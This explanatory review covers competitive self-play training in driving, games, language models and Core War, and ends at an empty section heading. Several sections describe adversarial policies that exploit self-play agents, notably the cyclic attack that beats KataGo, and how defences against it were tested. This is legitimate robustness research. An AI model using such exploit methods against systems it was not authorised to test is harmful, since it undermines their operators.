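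### Driving among copies

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a small neural network to drive, with no human driving data. The network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in their simulator, Gigaflow. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

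Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane. It loses reward for collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and accelerating or braking too sharply. The simulator gives each one random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No road user can see another's weights, so each must learn to cope with neighbours who may do any of these things.

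This self-play is only partly adversarial. Two drivers may compete for the same gap, but both lose reward if they crash, and neither gains by making the other fail. The results are therefore evidence for learning among agents of similar skill, but only weak evidence for learning against an adversary.

The team tested the policy on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best previous system on each, which researchers had trained or designed for that benchmark. In Waymax, which builds its scenarios from recordings of real traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of the 187. All the tests took place in simulation. The policy also averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but every other driver was a copy of it with a strong preference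 for safety, so this figure doesn't predict how it would fare among human drivers.

Traffic also differs from chess in that a better driver often causes less trouble for others, so improvement alone may not supply enough difficult situations. *TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play driving as an automatic curriculum in which better drivers create harder interactions. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the training data also became less informative as the drivers improved, because most of it was orderly driving from which the network had little left to learn. They discarded up to 80% of the data and kept the moments when an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

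Later studies disagree about what made Gigaflow work. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that performance keeps rising with more self-play experience. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that planners trained for 100 billion steps avoided collisions less well among cars that followed a standard rule-based model than one would expect from their record among copies of themselves. It attributes Gigaflow's success in unfamiliar traffic to the random reward weights. That is plausible, but Gigaflow trained for about ten times as many steps and acquired many of its harder skills only between 100 billion and a trillion steps, so scale may have mattered too.

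*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a separate attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas, using policies trained only on a map of Tartu in Estonia. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in scenarios constructed for the study, but they did worse than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Practising only with copies of itself could easily lead a driver to expect such cooperation, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that self-play drivers may diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate with people.

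Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared their policy mainly with earlier specialist systems, which differed from it in data, design and computing time. To measure how much self-play contributed, they would also need to train the same network for just as long among scripted drivers with equally varied behavior.

### Can simple games teach mathematics?

SPIRAL tested whether training on simple games improves mathematical reasoning, a much larger leap than from simulated traffic to a test that also involves roads and other vehicles. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. The same model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. The winner received a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

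Some games favor one side, which can distort training. For example, the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often even if both play equally well. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the result. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model in one experiment gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, its score rose from 40% to 47%.

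The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Models with "Base" in their names have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The imitation column shows each model's score after it was trained to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
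| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play, but the two models that had already been trained further gained 2 points or less. Every model scored higher on average with self-play than with imitation, although Llama scored higher with imitation on two of the mathematics tests. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation alone produced more than half of the gain.

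Some of the base models' improvement was probably in basic skills. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash than a program that moved at random. A base model may have trouble producing a legal move in the required format, and learning to follow instructions carefully could also improve its scores on mathematics tests. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6% of its matches against Gemini across six games, close to the self-play model's 59.5%.

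Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that gains in reasoning depend on training against an opponent that also improves. Training collapsed when the model played against random moves. Playing against a fixed language model raised its reasoning scores at first, but they then stopped improving. They conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The rise in win rate from 0% to 62.5% does not prove this, because real improvement would also raise the win rate. But the model still lost more than a third of its games, so the opponent had not become too easy to beat. The reasoning scores more likely stopped improving because the opponent no longer presented new problems.

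Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent's adaptation, because the fixed opponents also differed from the self-play opponent in strength, style and variety. A better control would be to save the opponents from one self-play run and train a new model against them in the same order, much as Zaman and colleagues did with parasites in Avida.

The team also looked for signs of transfer in the models' reasoning by asking GPT-4.1 to label the methods used in games and in mathematics. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% and 28%, respectively. This fits the idea that methods learned in games carry over to mathematics, but other kinds of successful reinforcement learning might also make a model work more methodically on both.

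Liu, Yu and colleagues also claim that each game teaches a particular kind of skill. When three models, each trained on a single game, played one another at Pig Dice, a game of chance, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its matches and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. But against Gemini, all three won about 98% of their Pig Dice games, and their results in two other unfamiliar games were also similar. It is therefore uncertain whether each game teaches a different skill.

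*Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, argues that rewarding only wins and losses encourages tricks specific to one game. It gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks applicable elsewhere, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. If the argument is right, developers who want general skill have to select for it as well as for winning.

### Was it the competition?

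Competition supplies training data, uses computing time and sets tasks of suitable difficulty. Any of these could make a system more capable even without a rival, so the gains may not come from competition itself. This matters least for skill at the game being played. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of games to become so strong, and self-play supplied them at a standard of play that no collection of human games could have matched. But judging whether competition teaches skills that are useful elsewhere requires a comparison with what the same training effort would have achieved without it.

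The closest match on that question is in *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team first used distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate text written by a larger one. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, played games against itself and solved ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, writing out its reasoning each time. Some students learned from its games and others from an equal amount of text from its solutions. The team then used self-play to further train the students that had learned from SPIRAL's three games, on those same games. The scores below are averages over 13 reasoning tests.

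| Model | Before training | Imitating non-game reasoning | Imitating SPIRAL's games | Adding self-play on those games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 42.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 63.8% |

The smaller Qwen model gained almost exactly as much from imitating reasoning about games as from imitating reasoning about ordinary problems. The student models made most of their gains at this imitation stage, when they were not yet competing. Self-play then added 0.2 to 1.9 points.

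The reasoning was essential. When Li and colleagues removed it from their own set of games but kept the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8%, well below where it had started.

Li and colleagues mainly aimed to supply more games. They had a language model write 26 new ones, then checked each game by having a second model program it independently from the same rules. Imitating play on this larger set raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 62.5%, and self-play with a new training method raised it to 64.9%. Across the four models, the self-play stage added 0.3 to 2.8 points. With SPIRAL's older method on the same games, two of the four models finished this stage slightly below where they had started, so the benefit of an opponent depended heavily on how the training method used the results.

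With the amount of text held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the smaller Qwen model's average from 59.1% to 63.5%. This 4.4-point gain came entirely from imitation and was larger than the gain from self-play in any of the four models. This suggests that a good range of tasks may account for much of the apparent benefit of competition.

Self-play may be more useful than these results suggest. The students had already learned from a much stronger model, which may have taught them much of what they would otherwise have discovered by playing. Developers of the strongest models have no such teacher, so a method that generates its own practice could help them more. The experiment also lacks a control for the second stage. Li and colleagues write that ordinary problems with known answers have no further use after distillation, but these problems can also be used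 for reinforcement learning. Giving the same student an equal amount of that training would show what the opponent adds.

The gains also vary across model families. SPIRAL helped its Qwen base models a great deal but an instruction-tuned Llama only slightly. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SPIRAL's games helped GLM but not Mistral-Nemo, although the same Mistral model gained more than ten points from non-game reasoning. Results from Qwen models need particular caution because Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that some of them improve at mathematics even when the reward is unrelated to the correct answer. SPIRAL's training collapsed against random opponents, which is some evidence against this explanation for its gains but doesn't rule it out.

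All of these language models are also far smaller than those that leading AI companies now deploy, and most had received less training in reasoning. The DeepSeek model in SPIRAL, which had already learned to reason at length, gained only 1.4 points from self-play. That gain may be a better guide to what simple games would add to a current commercial model than the ten points gained by an untuned model.

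## Why can competition fail to produce progress?

A system can beat its latest opponent in every round of training and still finish no better than it started. This can happen whenever a change that helps against one opponent hurts against another, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example.

### Beating the last opponent

Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock, and each round of training produces the best reply to the version before. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each version always beats its predecessor, but version 300 plays scissors and so loses to version 1.

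Rock-paper-scissors is an intransitive game: A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Most games that people play seriously are only partly intransitive. A chess grandmaster beats a beginner whatever openings they choose. Skill also matters a great deal in the strategy video game StarCraft II, but between players of similar skill, an early attack tends to beat heavy investment in the economy, which beats early spending on defence, which beats the early attack. A learner can cycle through these strategies without improving its general skill.

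Competing populations can also cycle through the same strategies. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, coevolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player had three numbers that set how often it chose each move, and selection favoured the players that scored best against the other population. If one population played mostly paper, selection favoured scissors in the other, and then rock in the first. A full cycle took about 40 generations, and neither population made any lasting improvement.

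### Replying to the whole history

The learner could find the best reply to all its past moves instead of only the last one. A move's score is the number of past moves it would have beaten minus the number that would have beaten it. When two moves tie for the best score, the learner picks the one it has used less.

| Round | Past rock, paper, scissors | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Best reply |
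|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 | Scissors |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | Scissors |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | +1 | −2 | +1 | Rock |

The learner then plays each move three times before switching. After 12 rounds it has played rock 4 times, paper 5 times and scissors 3 times. After 30 rounds the counts are 10, 11 and 9, and after 300 they are 100, 101 and 99, so each move's share approaches one third. The tie rule speeds this up, since a learner that kept its current move whenever there was a tie would have played scissors in half of its first 12 rounds.

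In the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) recounts that John von Neumann proved every two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium, and that John Nash later extended the result to other games. After 300 rounds, the learner's average play is close to equilibrium, because an opponent that knew its exact frequencies could expect to win only one more game than it lost in every 300.

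This procedure is called fictitious play. According to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), George Brown proposed it in 1949, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average payoffs converge to those of perfect play. The latest version alone has no such guarantee. Version 300 in the example still plays a single move, so it loses every game to an opponent who knows that move. To benefit from the average, a developer has to keep the old versions and choose among them at random, or train one system to imitate the mixture.

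Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so that reducing it tenfold would take 100 times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) presents a game with ten moves per player in which the error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt[3]{t}$, which means 1,000 times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the root can be arbitrarily high. With a tenth root, the same reduction would take ten billion times as many rounds. These are worst cases, and the 2026 paper also reports that Karlin's rate holds for generalised forms of rock-paper-scissors, provided both players start and break ties in the same way.

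Fictitious play may never converge in games that are not zero-sum. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which it never reaches a Nash equilibrium. Robinson's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence for training like Gigaflow's, where both drivers lose reward in a crash.

### Forgetting and over-specialisation

A neural network can cycle through the same strategies during competitive training because it forgets. Once it loses its defence against an attack that no current opponent uses, that attack becomes effective again. This may be why Bansal and colleagues' simulated wrestlers did worse when they trained only against the latest version of their opponent.

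Miconi and Channon observed such losses in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. They evolved two populations of simulated creatures, built from hinged blocks, that competed for 500 generations to get closer to a cube than their opponents. They then matched the champion of every tenth generation against champions from the other population's whole history. In one run, some champions lost to opponents that their own ancestors had beaten. One of the populations also seemed to settle on one type of creature after about 120 generations, with only fine-tuning after that.

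Over-specialisation is a separate problem, in which a system never develops general skill in the first place. When two systems train together, each can learn to rely on the other's habits. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured this as "joint policy correlation" and described it as a severe problem for agents that learn independently. It also arises in cooperation, where two agents can coordinate through a private convention that is useless with anyone else.

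### What a rising score shows

Win rates within a training run can't reveal any of these failures. An agent playing itself always averages an even score, and its win rate against its previous version can stay at 100% without any progress, as it did in rock-paper-scissors.

Converting wins into ratings can make the problem worse. Suppose each version beats the one before it in 75% of games, and only neighbouring versions play one another. Under the Elo model, that win rate corresponds to a gap of about 191 points, so version 31 gets a rating about 5,700 points above version 1. But if the versions cycle through three strategies, version 31 uses the same strategy as version 1, so it is no stronger.

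In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller addressed the problem of measuring progress in simulations of pursuit and evasion. Their method resembles the time-shift experiments on bacteria and phage. The best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one, and the results form a grid of light and dark cells. Steady progress appears as wider margins over older opponents, while regular cycling produces diagonal bands of wins and losses.

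Published grids are harder to read. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can also produce the patchwork, which researchers had sometimes taken as evidence of cycling. They therefore recommend checking such a grid against measures specific to the problem, such as how often each population plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

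A competitor that can beat every earlier opponent may still lose to new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against earlier ones, and global progress, against new ones. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which simulated predators and prey evolved either against the other side's latest champion or against a "Hall of Fame" that included its earlier champions. Individuals that evolved against the Hall of Fame were better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances they lost to individuals that had evolved without it.

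Simione and Nolfi write that, by 2019, competitive coevolution had shown no evidence of long-term global progress and most often led to a cycle in which strategies were abandoned and later rediscovered. This can't be true of competitive training in general, since AlphaZero beat a chess program it had never trained against. But their finding suggests that such progress depends on the game and the training method.

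### Pools, leagues and response oracles

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep frozen earlier versions in the opponent pool. Choosing among them uniformly wastes many games on opponents that the system already beats. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which selects past opponents more often if they have a higher win rate against the system being trained.

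AlphaStar also had opponents that trained specifically to find weaknesses. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes a league of three kinds of agent, all of which started by imitating human games. Main agents trained against themselves and every frozen player in the league. Main exploiters trained against the main agents, and league exploiters against all the frozen players. Each agent periodically added frozen copies of itself to the league, and the training program could then reset an exploiter to its starting point to make it look for a new weakness.

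An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general, so it can find weaknesses that ordinary self-play misses. If a reckless early attack fails against most opponents, main agents seldom use it and so get little practice defending against it. The same attack is a good choice for a main exploiter if it beats the current main agent.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players in online games, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). This is much better evidence of progress than any result within the league, but it doesn't separate what the league contributed from what AlphaStar learned by imitating human games. It also doesn't show that the exploiters had found every weakness. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports that exploiters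 given particular goals were much better at finding weaknesses than the kind AlphaStar originally used.

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, a method that chooses the mixture of opponents more systematically. It keeps a list of policies, plays them against one another and records the average results in a table. The method then calculates a mixture of these policies, such as the Nash equilibrium of the table, and uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against that mixture. The new policy joins the list and the process repeats.

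In rock-paper-scissors this works very quickly. If the list contains only rock, the best reply is paper. With rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is to play only paper, because paper beats rock. The best reply to that is scissors. With all three moves on the list, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time, and no reply improves on it. Fictitious play was still slightly off the equilibrium after 300 rounds.

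Lanctot and colleagues found that Policy Space Response Oracles significantly reduced agents' dependence on the partners they had trained with, and produced robust counter-strategies in a competitive game with hidden information. But in a large game, each new policy needs its own training run, which may find only a mediocre response to the existing policies. The table of results for each pair of policies also grows quickly, from 45 pairings for 10 policies to 4,950 for 100. Researchers are still trying to make the method more efficient, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

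A large pool of policies is of little use if they all play alike. Lanctot and colleagues suggested penalising new policies for resembling old ones, but left this to future work. Others have since taken up the idea, and the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites work on policy diversity specifically for intransitive games. This work aims to fill the pool with policies that pose different threats instead of slightly stronger copies of the same policy.

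### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs against a growing pool of opponents in Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, two or more small programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. They take turns executing one instruction each, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior dies when it has no running processes left, so a common attack is to write process-ending instructions where an opponent will execute them. People have written hundreds of warriors, so researchers can test evolved ones against opponents from outside the training run.

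OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. At each step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed reward. In a battle between two, a warrior scores 1 if both survive to the end, and 1.5 if it kills its opponent halfway through and then survives. The search method, MAP-Elites, sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. It keeps the best warrior in each cell, so an unusual warrior can stay in the grid even if other kinds score higher.

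In the first experiment, the team ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved program could win or tie. But a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average.

The first figure is much less impressive than it looks. If each program's results were independent of the others', ten programs that each beat or tied 27.9% of opponents would together beat or tie about 96%. The set had 294 programs, each trained to beat at least one opponent. The results weren't independent, since some human warriors are harder to beat than others and many evolved programs probably shared weaknesses. Even so, the set's score is weak evidence of how well any one program would cope with a new opponent.

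The second experiment started a run of many rounds from each of 96 human-written warriors. In the first round, the search looked for a program that could beat the human-written warrior. In later rounds, it looked for one that did well in a battle with the champions of up to $K$ previous rounds. With $K=1$ each program faced only the last champion, and with $K=10$ it faced the last ten. The team measured a program's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied in one-on-one battles. Nearly all of the 317 were new to the program, since each run began with one human-written opponent and then used its own champions.

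Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length the team tried. One program, selected as an example of strong performance, beat or tied 84.5% of the human warriors. This is evidence of global progress. It is also useful in practice because the method produced more robust programs without optimising them directly against a large collection of human opponents, as Sakana AI's blog post about the research, *Digital Red Queen*, points out.

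Generality rose even at $K=1$, although the rock-paper-scissors example suggests that these runs would cycle endlessly. Core War evidently rewards some general skill as well as good match-ups. The $K=1$ runs also retained some memory of earlier rounds, because each round's search started from all the previous champions, including those the new program no longer had to fight.

Cycles did occur, but the longer history reduced them. Kumar and colleagues counted every set of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. The total across all runs fell by 77% between $K=1$ and $K=10$. This count comes close to measuring the training goal, because no cycle would be possible if every new champion beat all its predecessors. The fall is therefore evidence of historical progress, but the battles with human warriors are a better test of whether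 the programs became generally stronger.

The comparison between one round and many does not control for the amount of computation. The one-opponent searches ran for 1,000 steps each, and the paper doesn't state how many steps each round of the longer runs used. If it was also 1,000, ten rounds involved ten times as much search. The later rounds also started from successful programs, whereas the one-opponent searches did not start from the human warriors. Some of the gain in generality could therefore come from more search or better starting points. A control that used the same total amount of search against the original opponent would test whether more search explains the gain. Another, using a fixed and varied set of ten opponents, would show how much the changing opposition contributed.

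The team also reports that separate runs converged on similar behaviour, which they compare with the independent evolution of eyes in different animals. The programs' score profiles against the human warriors varied less between runs as the rounds went on, but their source code did not become more alike by the team's measure. The convergence is weak, appearing only in statistics over many runs, and on the team's fitted trend it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Some of it may also be a side effect of rising generality, because programs that beat most of the same 317 opponents will have similar scores whether or not they fight in the same way. Within a single run that keeps its whole history in play, change slows partly because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition.

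Finally, the team stopped protecting diversity by putting all programs into a single cell of the grid, so that only the highest-scoring one survived. This significantly lowered performance in every round, and more so in later rounds. Diversity therefore helps the search find a warrior that can beat its predecessors. But the test measured success against those training opponents, so it doesn't show whether diversity also made the champions more general or less likely to form cycles.

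## Do systems trained by self-play cope with unfamiliar opponents?

Systems trained by self-play often do well against unfamiliar opponents that play in ordinary ways, but badly against opponents trained to find their mistakes. AlphaZero beat a chess program it had never trained against, yet a Go program of the same type lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Self-play agents can also be poor partners for people, who don't share the habits the agents developed by playing with copies of themselves.

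### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much a system loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u(\pi,o)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ against opponent $o$, and let $v$ be the average score when both sides play perfectly. Then

$$\mathrm{exploitability}(\pi)=v-\min_o u(\pi,o)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, $v$ is 0. A player who always chooses rock scores −1 against paper, so their exploitability is 1, the highest possible. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, and its exploitability is 0.

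Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can calculate a program's lowest average score across all possible opponents. But any opponent that beats the program gives a lower limit on the program's exploitability. If the opponent wins 97% of games and plays each colour equally often, the program's average score is 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94, so its exploitability is at least 0.94.

A program can be both strong and highly exploitable, like policy A in the ten-opponent example, which won most of its games but nearly always lost to one opponent. Self-play can fail to fix weaknesses because it trains only on positions that the system and its copies reach. Suppose a program always loses from a certain kind of position, which comes up in one self-play game in 10,000. Learning to handle it would change the result of at most one game in 10,000, so self-play provides very little training signal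 to fix the weakness, even though an opponent that can steer every game into such a position will win every game.

In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, which share its mistakes. If a Go program wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, its copy does too and has no reason to attack the group, so the program doesn't lose games because of the mistake. A program that reached a Nash equilibrium through self-play would have no weakness to exploit, but the proofs that self-play reaches one cover idealised procedures such as fictitious play, not a neural network trained on a sample of games.

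### Winning by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They stopped each robot from learning further and used reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it. The opponent got less than 3% as much training experience as the robot had. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained this way to make a particular system play badly.

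In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never learned to stand up. It collapsed on the ground in odd postures, and the runner often stumbled and fell. The blocker won 86% of its games.

The team then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner now beat the adversarial blocker almost every time, although it did worse against normal blockers. The adversary had therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

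These robots were not especially skilled, so better players might have been harder to fool. Testing this required a victim that already played far better than people.

### How an adversary beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. It picks moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The team estimated that KataGo, at 4,096 visits per move, was much stronger than the best human players.

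The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run positions through KataGo's network but had no access to the weights, which stayed fixed throughout. The adversary's own network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the team started with an early version that didn't search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or allowed more search.

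The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing time as training KataGo. After the team patched KataGo to prevent these early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

A new adversary trained against the patched KataGo found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but for most of the game it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

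This "cyclic attack" won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence.

The same adversary lost to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that cycles like this become less common in real games such as Go as players improve. That may be true among players who are all trying to play well, but KataGo still lost to an opponent that was bad at Go in general.

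Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to exploit the same weakness in several other leading Go programs.

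### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table gives the adversaries' win rates at different amounts of search by the defending program. The adversaries always used 600 visits. Computing time is in days on one V100 graphics processor, and the adversaries' totals include time spent on the earlier adversaries they started from.

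| Defence | Attack | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's GPU-days | Defender's GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | | 97% | | 2,223 | 21,681 |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | | | 1,865 | 33,482 |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | | 65% | 27% | 4,476 | 33,482 |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | | 75% | 56% | 3,671 | 41,511 |
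| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | | 59% | 42% | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate attacker, from an early non-cyclic version | 81% | 4% | | 1,401 | 28,296 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate attacker, from the original cyclic one | 91% | 5% | | 2,434 | 28,296 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | | | 78% | 2,632 | 563 |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began to play a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but new adversaries still beat KataGo. One used a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones even though a rule against repeating a board position stops it from recapturing.

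The developers then added positions from two of the new attacks. The cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues retrained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the defender's total, and it beat the repaired program 75% of the time, a weakness that tests against only the existing attacks would have missed.

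In the next defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In each defence round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. New attacks still succeeded, mostly by changing the size of the ring or the arrangement of stones inside it. The cause wasn't the forgetting that leads to cycles in competitive training, because KataGo's training data still included games from earlier rounds and it learned to beat all the earlier attackers.

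This second defence gave partial protection. Both of the separately trained adversaries won most of their games at 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play, but very few at 4,096. The last attacker in the series kept winning at much higher visit counts, so the program still had weaknesses that a better attack could exploit. The hardened program also lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from, when both used 4,096 visits.

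The final defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The team therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but a cyclic adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

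The attacker used 467% as much computing time in total as the transformer, so the result doesn't show that such an attack takes little compute. But most of that time went into training the original adversary against KataGo, and the transformer had received little training for a Go program. The result is better evidence that convolution didn't cause the vulnerability, since even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

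### Go programs in 2026

Go programs still don't appear to have solved this problem. Tseng and colleagues mention that another team's hybrid of convolution and transformer resisted cyclic positions better but remained vulnerable. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, records a March 2024 game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo by hand. KataGo was using only one visit per move, and according to the site, winning requires more precision as the program searches further.

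In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin won the deciding game with calm, territorial play, so the match tested KataGo's ordinary strength rather than its resistance to the cyclic attack. He needed a two-stone advantage to win this way, whereas Pelrine had beaten an earlier KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

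Shin also remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play could cause this, because a program that has only played equally strong opponents would have gained little from setting traps that only a weaker player would fall for.

That summer KataGo also adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, claims much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Fewer misreadings might make cyclic attacks harder, but the earlier transformer's losses are a reason for caution. Testing this would require training new adversaries against the new networks, and no such test seems to have been published by October 2026.

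### Unfamiliar partners

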